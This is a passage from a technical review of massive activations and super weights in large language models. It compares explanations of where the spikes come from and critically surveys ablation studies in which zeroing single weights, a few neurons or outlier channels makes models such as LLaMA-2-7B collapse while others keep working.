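where cos(s, h) measures how closely the input points in the direction s. (The last line of their own derivation leaves out the squares, but they follow from the line before.)

In LLaMA-2-7B, the channels with massive activations all have nearly the same s, so a token well aligned with s produces massive activations in all of them at once. The ratio between two channels' activations is then the ratio of their eigenvalues, which is why the spikes in channels 2533 and 1415 have an almost fixed ratio.

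Another group's measurements allow a rough check of the formula. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) reports a λ of 17.6 and a cosine of 0.46 for the first token at the early spike block of Qwen3-8B. With 4,096 channels, the formula gives 17.6 × 4,096 × 0.46², or about 15,000. At a cosine of 0.05, it would give only 180. In three vision-language models that connect an image encoder to Qwen3-8B, the measured spike after that block is between 13,440 and 24,448, so the estimate of 15,000 has the right order of magnitude.

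The two explanations overlap when s has nearly all its weight on one channel, because (s · h)² is then essentially that channel's squared value, and the direction is the gating channel. They differ when s is spread across several channels. Suppose s has a weight of 0.8 on channel A and 0.6 on channel B, and A has a value of 6. The squared projection is about 23 if B is 0, about 92 if B is 8, and zero if B is −8. A is the same in all three cases, so A alone would not control the spike.

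The swap test cannot distinguish these cases because it puts one huge number into channel 894, and any direction with a sizeable weight on that channel would respond. Channels 0 and 1742 would fail the test in either case, as long as s has little weight on them.

### How the first token gets the trigger value

On both accounts, the spike block only amplifies its input, so an earlier part of the model must make the first token's input unusual. Sun and colleagues (2026) trace this to attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block multiplies the token's vector by the same matrix in every text. In the early layers, these matrices push the vector towards s. Full stops and line breaks can be affected in a similar way, because many early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

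Almost any token can become a spike token when it comes first in a text. Sun and colleagues put each of LLaMA-2-7B's 32,000 tokens at the start of a text, and 31,887 of them became spike tokens. The share was above 98 percent in all seven models they tested, and most of the exceptions were characters from rare scripts that seldom appeared in the training data.

Ngnawé and colleagues fed artificial vectors into the first position of Qwen3-4B to see which ones produce a spike. An ordinary token starts with a vector of length 1.1, and the early blocks add vectors with a length of 20 to 34. These additions largely determine the direction of the sum, so a short starting vector pointing in any direction reaches the block that produces the spike with a cosine of 0.88 to the direction that triggers it. A starting vector as long as the additions keeps its own direction and produces no spike.

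Not every model has its massive activations at the first token. Oh and colleagues found that Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop instead, unless the text opens with a special beginning-of-text token. An experimenter who assumes that the spike is at the first token could therefore test a token without one.

### Does SiLU leave the gate values unchanged?

Mao and colleagues object to the step that replaces SiLU(z) with z. Sun and colleagues show evidence for it from LLaMA-2-7B, and say that other models share the general mechanism but differ in the details. To test it, both groups compare a token's list of gate inputs before and after SiLU. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine between the two lists and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. Mao and colleagues obtained these averages for the first token:

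| Model | Cosine | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B comes close, and that the explanation based on this assumption holds for only a small number of models.

By these measures, the assumption fails for the list as a whole, most clearly in the two Qwen-based models. But each list covers thousands of hidden units, and the spike comes from only one to three of them. SiLU removes most negative values, so a model can score low because many units unrelated to the spike have large negative gate inputs. If SiLU set every negative value to zero and left every positive one unchanged, both measures would equal the square root of the positive values' share of the squared length.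 The two figures for Ministral-3-3B, 0.7895 and 0.7897, fit this pattern almost exactly, with a share of 62 percent. SiLU barely changes a strongly positive gate input. In the one-unit example, it changes 13.6 by about one part in a million.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested more directly whether the simplification leads to the wrong trigger. They searched for the input direction that produces the largest spike with SiLU included, and compared it with the eigenvector from the simplified formula. In six language models, five of them from the Qwen family, the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999. Most of these measurements were made in later blocks, which produce spikes at image tokens, but the early spike block of Qwen3-8B gave the same result.

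The simplified formula wrongly predicts the same output for an input and its exact opposite, because it squares the projection. When Ngnawé and colleagues tested both signs of the direction with the largest eigenvalue on the real blocks, one produced outputs between −86,000 and −608,000 and the other produced almost nothing. They had to measure the sign of the real spike before they could choose the right eigenvector. The theorem by Mao and colleagues avoids this problem because its coefficients depend on the sign of the gate weight.

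Neither explanation covers every way a massive activation can arise. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch with different feed-forward blocks. The gated version reached a maximum activation of 3,818. An older design with no gate reached 3,369, although it never multiplies two copies of the input. The maximum was 688 when a single linear layer replaced each feed-forward block, and 637 when the model had only attention blocks. In the last two models, the values built up gradually over many layers.

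### How to tell a channel from a direction

The simplest test needs only the weights. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, a researcher would compute the trigger direction s of the spike block and square its entry for channel 894. The squares of all the entries add up to one, so a value of 0.95 would mean the trigger is effectively a single channel, while 0.2 would mean channel 894 is only the largest part of a wider pattern. The direction s and the measured value of channel 894 must refer to the same version of the input. Mao and colleagues measure the channel after RMSNorm's learned weights have rescaled it, while Sun and colleagues move those weights into the matrices. How the weights are handled makes a large difference. When Ngnawé and colleagues left them out altogether, the eigenvectors they obtained were at right angles to the true trigger.

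Two changes to a real first token would then test the result by experiment:

1. Lower channel 894 from 8.8 to an ordinary value such as 0.5, and raise other channels until the projection on s is back at its original level. If the channel is the trigger the spike should disappear, and if the direction is the trigger it should survive.
2. Keep channel 894 at 8.8 and change other channels until the projection on s is zero. Here the predictions are reversed.

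Each change needs a control in which the researcher alters the same vector by the same amount in a random direction. If s lies almost entirely along channel 894, both changes require enormous values elsewhere, and the two explanations are the same for practical purposes.

In the closest existing experiment, Ngnawé and colleagues removed the component along the trigger direction from the input of the block that produces spikes at image tokens. On unaltered images, this eliminated the spikes in six of ten models and reduced their frequency by 45 to 81 percent in the other four. Removing a random direction didn't change how often they occurred. So the trigger direction matters, at least for image tokens, but the experiment doesn't show whether one channel makes up most of that direction.

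Setting channel 894 to zero removes the whole trigger only if the trigger is that channel alone. If the trigger is a direction spread over many channels, the ablation removes only part of it, so a spike that survives would not show that the trigger is unimportant.

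## What happened when researchers removed the largest activations, or the weights behind them?

Three groups ran removal experiments on large models in 2024. One deleted the massive activations, another removed a single weight, and the third removed a few hidden units. Two later studies searched whole models for small sets of neurons whose removal makes the model collapse. The models in all five studies were released between 2023 and early 2025.

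### Zeroing the massive activations

Sun and colleagues (2024) ran LLaMA-2-7B normally through the second layer, where its massive activations first appear. They then overwrote these activations with fixed values and let the remaining layers run as usual. They did the same after the fourth layer of LLaMA-2-13B. They tried two replacements, zero and each activation's average over 100 texts. Each time, they replaced all the massive activations together, up to four values in the 7B model and two in the 13B model.

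| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on PG-19 (books) | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to average | 5.47 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | Set to average | 4.88 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

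Random guessing would score about 40 percent on these five tasks, so both models do slightly worse than guessing once the activations are set to zero. The "infinite" perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B presumably means a number too large for the computer's number format, since softmax gives every token a probability above zero and the exact figure must therefore be finite. The limit is 65,504 in the 16-bit format that many researchers use for such models. LLaMA-2-7B may therefore be only somewhat more damaged than LLaMA-2-13B, whose loss on WikiText rose by 7.1 nats.

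As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop, so overwriting a few values does not always break the model. But zeroing a value of 0.2 changes it by only 0.2, while zeroing the largest massive activation changes it by more than 2,500. The control therefore cannot show whether the model depends on the particular channels with massive activations or would fail after any change of that size.

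Sun and colleagues zeroed the massive activations together, so their result shows that LLaMA-2-7B needs at least one of them, but not which one. They also observed that a text without a full stop or line break has massive activations only at its first token. The model can continue such texts, so it doesn't always need the pair at the full stop. It may need both of the values at the first token, one in particular, or only one, no matter which. Zeroing them one at a time would distinguish these cases.

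The experiment with averages is evidence against the idea that massive activations switch coherence on for some prompts and off for others. Such a switch would need different values on those prompts, but the models performed as well as before when the activations had the same values in every text. The activations also vary little in normal use. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two values average −1,278 and −788, with standard deviations of only 15 and 8. Zero is far outside that range, which may be one reason setting them to zero does so much more damage than setting them to their averages.

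The averages preserve the large difference between tokens. In LLaMA-2-7B, channel 2533 still holds about 2,557 at the first token and ordinary values at most others. The activation could therefore mark the first token as special, and the later layers could depend on that mark in every text. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to bias terms, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

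### Removing a single weight

Yu and colleagues (2024) came closest to finding a single necessary component. They zeroed one weight in Llama-7B, the "super weight" that connects hidden unit 7003 to channel 3968 in the third layer's W_down matrix. For comparison, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than it.

| Llama-7B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 (web text) | Mean accuracy on seven tasks |
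|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other weights removed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 721 | 476 | 50.1% |

Across 500 prompts, removing the super weight made "the" about twice as likely, the full stop about five times as likely, and the comma about ten times as likely.

The last row of the table reports a test of whether the weight matters only because it produces the massive activation. If so, restoring the activation should repair the model. Restoring it recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy but removed only about 10 percent of the added loss. The accuracy figure drops to 31 percent without the two tasks whose scores may be a copying error, and accuracy on LAMBADA rose only to 12.8 percent.

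Most of the damage therefore seems to reach the output by another route. Yu and colleagues note that the super weight affects its channel at every token, whereas the massive activation appears only at particular tokens. A missing second spike could also explain part of the damage, if Llama-7B has spikes at two tokens, as LLaMA-2-7B does, and Yu and colleagues restored only one.

Some models have several super weights. To find them, Yu and colleagues look for a spike in both the input and the output of W_down and delete the weight that connects the two. They repeat this until the largest activations have mostly disappeared. They list one super weight each for Llama-7B, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, two for Llama-13B, three for Llama-30B, four for OLMo-7B and six for Phi-3-mini. Most of the team worked at Apple, whose summary of the research describes super weights as a very small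 set of parameters and only "in some cases, a single parameter".

The number also depends on the kind of component a researcher counts. Phi-3-mini's six super weights connect two hidden units, in two different layers, to the same three channels, so a researcher would report two critical components if counting hidden units and three if counting channels.

### Removing or keeping a few hidden units

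In the feed-forward block where the massive activations arise, Oh and colleagues removed the five hidden units with the largest values at the beginning-of-text token. In a separate test, they kept only those five, which in Llama-3-8B meant removing 14,331 of the block's 14,336 hidden units. Both tests left the other layers intact.

The table gives perplexity on WikiText, followed by mean accuracy on the five tasks that Sun and colleagues used.

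| Model | Intact | Five units removed | Only those five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 (73.0%) | 105 (39.4%) | 10.2 (71.0%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.68 (80.1%) | 11,136 (38.9%) | 3.47 (59.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.41 (81.3%) | 1,786 (38.1%) | 2.47 (76.4%) |

In Llama-3-8B, removing the five units adds 2.9 nats of loss, while removing the other 14,331 adds only 0.6. The five are therefore jointly necessary by the 2.3-nat threshold, and nearly sufficient for the work of this one block. The chat version merely repeated the user's prompt when the five were removed, but it could still write an answer when they were the only units kept in the block.

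In Llama models with up to 13 billion weights, keeping only the largest unit restored accuracy almost to normal. This doesn't show that the unit is necessary, because another unit might have the same effect in its absence. Removing as few as three units clearly reduced accuracy in Llama models, but much larger removals did almost no damage to Gemma-2 models.

The larger Llama models needed around 30 units to maintain their performance. When researchers kept just the top five units in Llama-3-70B, its perplexity rose only slightly, but its accuracy on a set of difficult school science questions fell from 64.2 to 25.6 percent, about the level of guessing.

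Oh and colleagues also showed that further training can reduce the dependence. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B while setting a random 80 percent of the five units' input weights to zero, and gradually lowered that share to zero by the end. The training changed only a small set of added weights, so the original units were still there afterwards. When the researchers then removed the top three, accuracy fell from 76.4 to 72.7 percent, compared with a fall from 76.1 to 40.3 percent in a model fine-tuned without this procedure.

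The result depended on the fine-tuning method. With a different method, accuracy after the removal was 47.7 percent with the procedure and 40.4 percent without it. Still, in the successful case, 579 training steps were enough for the model to work without units it had previously needed, at least on multiple-choice tasks. A removal experiment can therefore show that a particular trained model needs a component, but not that every model of the same design must need it.

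### Zeroing several neurons together

Qin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) added random noise to a model's input 100 times and scored each neuron by the average size of the change in its activation, rather than starting from a known spike. They then zeroed neurons one by one in order of score, keeping the earlier ones at zero, until perplexity on a single 30-token passage had risen tenfold. They measured the damage on longer samples of text.

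They found a set that met this standard in each of 21 models. The sets contained 3 to 45 neurons, with a median of 5. Qin and colleagues' conference slides give a range of 3 to 10, which covers 15 of the 21 models. The number of neurons doesn't follow the size of the model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct collapsed after losing 3 neurons, as did the smallest model, with half a billion weights, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost 45 before it met the standard.

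The sets of critical neurons were stable across texts and training. For one model, passages in five languages all led to the same three neurons. The seven neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were also critical in the original Llama-3-70B, where zeroing them raised perplexity from 4.35 to about 33 million.

The search adds neurons in a fixed order and stops at the first collapse, so it may not find the smallest set that causes collapse. Many of the 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could be irrelevant to it.

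The collapse can be abrupt. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France. With the first neuron on the list set to zero, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74. With the first two at zero, the probability was 0.46, and "Paris" was still the top choice. With all three at zero, the probability dropped to 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher. Zeroing the second neuron added about 0.5 nats to the loss on "Paris", and zeroing the third added more than 11.

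The model seems to need at least one of the three neurons, but the results would look much the same if the third alone were necessary. To tell the difference, a researcher has to zero only the third neuron. Qin and colleagues tested every combination in two smaller models, each with four critical neurons. The table gives the resulting perplexities.

| Neurons set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
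|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, the increases in loss from removing each of the four alone add up to 0.09 nats, but removing all four together increases loss by 11.4 nats. When only one of the four is kept, the 1B model performs about equally well whichever one it is, but the 3B model's perplexity ranges from 15.4 with the best one to 30.2, more than double the normal level, with the worst.

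This is strong evidence of redundancy in these two models. For the other 19 models, Qin and colleagues report what happens as they remove neurons in order, as in the "Paris" example. Those results don't rule out a single necessary neuron that was removed last.

Qin and colleagues also checked whether rounding errors caused the collapse. They repeated the test on three models with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers and got almost identical perplexities, which rules out rounding as the cause. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, perplexity was about 1.59 million in all three formats. They also conclude that the critical neurons are not merely outliers in scale, but that doesn't follow, because a value of 400 is equally large in each format.

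The scoring method used by Qin and colleagues may favour massive activations. In a model with 2,048 channels, the noise they add to each token has a length of about 226, and tests by Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that a starting vector that long can prevent the spike from forming. If the noise removes a spike of several hundred, the neuron behind it will get a very high score. However, when Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by activation size alone in three models of about 70 billion weights, removing the top 1,000 did not cause a comparable collapse. It is therefore unclear how much the critical neurons overlap with those that produce massive activations.

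### Does this contradict the super weight result?

Llama-7B broke down after losing one weight, while the two Llama-3.2 models hardly changed after losing any one critical neuron. Removing the super weight raised the loss by 5.4 nats, more than removing the critical neurons did in 5 of the 21 models. These figures don't support the clear division that Qin and colleagues draw when they write that removing single weights only reduces accuracy, whereas removing the critical neurons they identified causes a complete loss of language.

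The studies remove different units. Most of the critical neurons are at the W_down step. If such a neuron is one number in the output of W_down, zeroing it removes everything the block adds to one channel, which is equivalent to deleting a whole row of the matrix. A super weight is a single entry in such a row. Deleting the row should do at least as much damage as deleting the entry, so the difference in units doesn't explain why removing single neurons did so little. The cause is probably a difference between the models.

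Phi-3-mini is the only model that appears in both studies, and the two results for it are compatible. Yu and colleagues list six super weights, each in a different row of W_down or in a different layer. Qin and colleagues needed 13 neurons to cause a collapse, and those 13 could include the six rows.

The effect of removing one spike may differ between models because they have different numbers of spike channels. Suppose researchers remove the value of 2,622 from a first token in LLaMA-2-7B but leave the 1,547 in the other channel. RMSNorm then divides the vector by about 24 instead of 48, so an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.008 instead of 0.004. The next block still receives a vector that is close to zero outside the spike. Ordinary values return to a normal size only when every spike is gone. A model with four spike channels could therefore keep working after losing any three, while a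 model with only one could fail after losing it.

This explanation is a conjecture, and one finding counts against it. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B, the model collapsed even though a quarter of the massive activation remained, which should have been enough to dominate the vector.

Mao and colleagues traced the spike in LLaMA-3.2-1B to one hidden unit, number 1417, so removing that unit should weaken the spike in all its channels at once. Qin and colleagues didn't single it out, but they zeroed the 10, 100 and 1,000 highest-scoring neurons at the W_up and W_gate steps. In the chat version of the same model, perplexity rose from 17.9 to 73.6 with 10 neurons zeroed, and only to 77.6 with 100. A few of the first ten must therefore account for most of this damage.

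If unit 1417 is among those ten, removing the source of the spike raises this model's loss by around 1.4 nats, below the 2.3-nat threshold for collapse. The four critical neurons would then have to do more than carry the spike, because removing them raises the loss by 11.4 nats. Zeroing unit 1417 alone would settle the question.

With 1,000 W_up and W_gate neurons set to zero, perplexity rose 17-fold to 307 in the 1B model and 37-fold to 498 in the 3B model. Both increases exceed the tenfold rise that Qin and colleagues count as catastrophic, yet they describe the damage as mild and conclude that only the W_down step is critical. Their evidence shows that zeroing far fewer neurons causes a collapse at the W_down step, but not that the other steps are safe to remove.

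### Removing neurons from vision-language models

Vision-language models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tested two of them, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with about seven billion weights. They asked each model to describe images of ten kinds of object, ranked its neurons, and zeroed more and more of them. They said a model had collapsed when its perplexity rose at least tenfold in one step and its description no longer matched the image.

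LLaVA collapsed after losing four neurons at the W_down step or five at the W_gate step, whatever the images showed. At the W_down step, perplexity rose from between 2 and 3.3 to more than 10,000, and the model produced empty answers or repeated characters. InstructBLIP didn't collapse until it had lost between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons at the W_down step, depending on the kind of object, or 0.8 to 11 percent of the 131,072 outputs at that step.

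In both models, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect. Zeroing neurons in the parts that process images made the descriptions inaccurate but never caused a tenfold rise in perplexity. In LLaVA's image encoder, the descriptions became inaccurate only when researchers zeroed 17 to 30 percent of the neurons.

The text began to deteriorate before perplexity jumped. As Lu and colleagues zeroed the first few W_gate neurons in LLaVA, perplexity stayed nearly level, but a score for how well the description matched the image fell from 31 to 21. They treat anything below 22 as no better than a random pairing. The descriptions already contained stray fragments such as "archivi". Measuring only perplexity can therefore miss a gradual loss of coherence before the sudden jump.

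Two of LLaVA's four W_down neurons are in the second layer and the other two are in layer 31, counting from one. LLaVA's language model descends from LLaMA-2-7B, where massive activations appear in the second layer and begin to shrink after layer 30. The first pair may therefore create the spikes in channels 2533 and 1415, and the second pair may cancel them.

If so, the pair in the second layer might be enough to cause the collapse, and the true number would be two or even one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set.

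InstructBLIP's much higher numbers may also reflect the ranking method more than the model. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, but for InstructBLIP they multiplied each activation by its gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the activation would affect the loss. A massive activation can have a very small gradient, because RMSNorm cancels most of the effect of making it slightly larger or smaller. This ranking could therefore put the most important neurons far down the list.

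InstructBLIP's language model descends from the original Llama-7B, the model that collapsed when Yu and colleagues removed one weight. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to move super weights, so a researcher could test InstructBLIP directly by zeroing channel 3968 in the output of the third layer's feed-forward block and leaving everything else intact. If InstructBLIP collapses, the figure of 1,000 or more neurons results from how the neurons were ranked. If it keeps writing normally, either its later training or the way it receives images has removed its dependence on that channel.

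## Does a large activation mean a large causal role?

Most of the removal experiments selected a very large value and tested how the model performed without it. Removing it severely impaired LLaMA-2-7B and Llama-7B. Other models keep predicting text normally after losing their largest activations, and in some models gate values smaller than 0.3 strongly affect grammar.

### Why size and effect differ

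The effect of deleting an activation depends on its size, the weights that multiply it in later blocks, normalisation, and whether later layers cancel or rebuild it. Either the weights or normalisation can cause deleting the smaller of two activations to have the larger effect.

Suppose a token's vector has only two channels, A with a value of 400 and B with a value of 2. A later block multiplies A by 0.001 and B by 1.5, then adds the two products.

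| | Sum without normalisation | Sum after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels intact | 3.4 | 0.012 |
| A set to zero | 3.0 | 2.121 |
| B set to zero | 0.4 | 0.001 |

Without normalisation, deleting B changes the sum by 3 and deleting A changes it by only 0.4, although A is 200 times larger. With RMSNorm, deleting A changes the sum by 2.1 and deleting B changes it by 0.01. Almost all of that 2.1 comes from the change in how B is scaled. While A is present, the root mean square is about 283, and dividing by it shrinks B to 0.007. Once A is deleted, B enters the block as 1.41. Deleting a large channel can therefore change the sum substantially even when the channel's own product contributes almost nothing to it.

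Deleting large channels together can hide their effects, because the effects may cancel out. If one channel adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, although deleting either one alone would change it by 5. Later layers may also add a deleted value back, which makes the channel seem unnecessary.

### Models that keep working without their massive activations

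Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zeroing experiment of Sun and colleagues (2024) on 18 open models. All but OLMo-2-7B have massive activations when the text opens with the special beginning-of-text token. In the other 17, the researchers set all the massive activations to zero where they first appear. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

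| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 0.00 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 0.01 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 0.04 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 2.31 |
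| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 2.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 3.22 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 6.54 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 7.47 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.69 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 15.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 54.4 |

Loss rises by at most 0.11 nats in eight of the 17 models, but by more than 6 nats in the Llama models, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Falcon-7B's loss rises just above the 2.3-nat threshold for collapse on WikiText, but by only 1.95 nats on web text.

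Sun and colleagues reported an infinite perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B, but Owen and colleagues measured a finite one. The damage Owen and colleagues measured is about as large as what Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA-2-13B.

Neither the design of the feed-forward block nor the model family predicts which models keep working. Phi-4 has gated blocks, like the Llama models, and hardly changes. Gemma-3-4B degrades badly, although the smaller and larger Gemma-3 models do not. Owen and colleagues found only a weak pattern. The most fragile models tend to be those whose massive activations rise within the first few layers, stay almost constant and fall quickly at the end. In Falcon-2-11B, which keeps working, they rise in several steps over the middle layers.

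This pattern could mean that some models survived only because the zeroing was incomplete. If massive activations build up over many layers, zeroing them where they first appear removes only the early part, and later layers may add the rest. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, zeroing the massive activations raises the loss by only about 0.005 nats, even though they grow too large for a 16-bit number format. But activations in the Gemma-3 models grow from layer to layer, so the zeroed values were probably well below the peak. Owen and colleagues write that their method effectively eliminated the massive activations. Measuring the same channels in every later layer after the zeroing would show whether that holds for each model.

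Removing the beginning-of-text token from Gemma-2-9B's input eliminates the massive activations and raises perplexity from 6.38 to 122.6, but this correlation doesn't show that losing the activations causes the damage. Zeroing the activations while keeping the token raises perplexity only to 7.09. Unless later layers rebuilt the zeroed activations, most of the damage must come from losing something else that the token provides.

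Models can also learn to work without ever developing massive activations. Owen and colleagues trained several versions of a Llama-style model with about one billion weights. The standard version had a maximum activation of 1,416 and a mean accuracy of 50.3 percent on seven tasks. Replacing RMSNorm with a function that squashes each value separately gave a maximum of 47 and an accuracy of 49.9 percent. When they also controlled the spread of the weights during training, the maximum was 45 and the accuracy was 50.3 percent.

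Language models can be fluent without massive activations, although some models depend on them. OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations and reaches a perplexity of 5.76. Its predecessor, OLMo-7B, has them and reaches 7.14, but collapses when they are removed.

### The largest weights can be the wrong ones

Yu and colleagues had already found that thousands of the largest weights in Llama-7B matter less than its super weight. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed weights in ten models. In five of them, they zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located by tracing activation spikes. In the other five, they chose weights by size alone, zeroing the two largest in the W_down matrices.

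Zeroing the weights that produce the spikes made all five models collapse. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951, and zeroing six in Phi-3-mini raised its perplexity from 9.48 to 3,543. The reported perplexities for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were infinite.

Zeroing the largest weights left perplexity unchanged to the second decimal in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and lowered it slightly in Gemma-2-9B-it, from 24.08 to 24.04. These weights were not small. The largest in the Qwen model reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

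Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models, but their evidence doesn't establish this because they searched for super weights in the five unaffected models by size alone. A search based on spikes might still find some. This is plausible for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, since Owen and colleagues found that both models collapse without their massive activations. Some weights must produce those activations, and the two largest weights are evidently not essential for doing so.

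A related model gives a more specific reason to doubt the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, built from Llama-3.1-8B, produces its spike through the same two hidden units as Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3-8B collapses without its super weights. A researcher could therefore zero the weights at the same coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and see whether it collapses too.

Gemma-2-9B-it is a better candidate for a model without super weights, because setting the original Gemma-2-9B's massive activations to zero raises its loss by only 0.11 nats.

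### Spikes in mixture-of-experts models

A search that starts from spikes can still lead to weights that don't matter. The evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to send each token to a few of them.

*Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post by Wesel (2025) for the company Ceramic AI, reports a search for super weights in four mixture-of-experts models. Wesel applied the search method of Yu and colleagues to every expert, counting values above 50 at the input and output of W_down as spikes. All four models had spikes that led to candidate super weights. When Wesel zeroed these weights, every model except Qwen3-MoE still wrote coherent text.

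Removing the candidate weights did not affect three of the models, so those weights are dispensable there. The spikes may still be necessary, because Wesel found that they remained after the removal, although they no longer appeared in both the input and output of W_down. Some candidates were also artefacts of the search, because their spikes appeared with one demonstration prompt but not in an average over 100 varied prompts.

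The Qwen3-MoE result has stronger support. Its super weights are in three experts (number 68 in layer 1, number 92 in layer 2 and number 82 in layer 3) that another group had already identified. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), which the peer-reviewed conference ICLR accepted for 2026, reports that removing these three "super experts" from the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes the model's output repetitive and uninformative. Removing them also makes its attention sinks collapse and especially harms its mathematical reasoning.

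The two experiments differ greatly in scale. Three experts contain roughly 14 million weights, about 0.046 percent of the model, while Wesel zeroed one weight in each. His claim is therefore much stronger, but his evidence for incoherent text is weaker.

The gibberish he shows comes from sampling at a temperature of 2.0. Sampling divides the model's scores by the temperature before softmax, so at 2.0 a token that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only 10 times as likely. This makes odd words far more common. A damaged model could produce gibberish at this setting and much better text at a lower one.

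At normal settings, the damaged model often ended its message before writing anything. Its logits also gave a higher probability to the marker that ends a message. An empty reply is a serious failure, but it doesn't show that the model can no longer form sentences. Blocking the end marker at a normal temperature would show what the model writes when it has to continue.

The damaged model also scored above chance on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Wesel compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters. He notes that the damaged model may still do some of the relevant computation without being able to express the result.

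Wesel suggests that Qwen3-MoE is vulnerable because its developers balanced the work among experts over very large batches of text, which lets individual experts specialise more. He did not test this idea, because that would require expensive training runs.

Extreme values in the last layer appear to matter much less in the same family of models. Wesel saw spikes in many experts of Qwen3-MoE's final layer but could stop coherent output without removing them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a control experiment that removed the last layer's outlier experts. In the sample outputs, the model still starts to work through math problems in clear English. These are only examples, but they fit the idea that an early spike has more opportunity to affect the result because many later layers depend on it.

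### Large channels in the last layer

The link between an activation's size and its effect is easier to analyse in the last layer. Its values go straight into the calculation of the word scores, with no later blocks to rebuild or cancel them.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied outlier channels in the last layer of eight models. They ranked all last-layer values from 50,000 passages by magnitude and counted a channel as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1 percent. They then set all of a model's outlier channels to zero and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly. The table gives the average size of the outlier channels in standard deviations above the mean magnitude.

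| Model | Outlier channels | Average size | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
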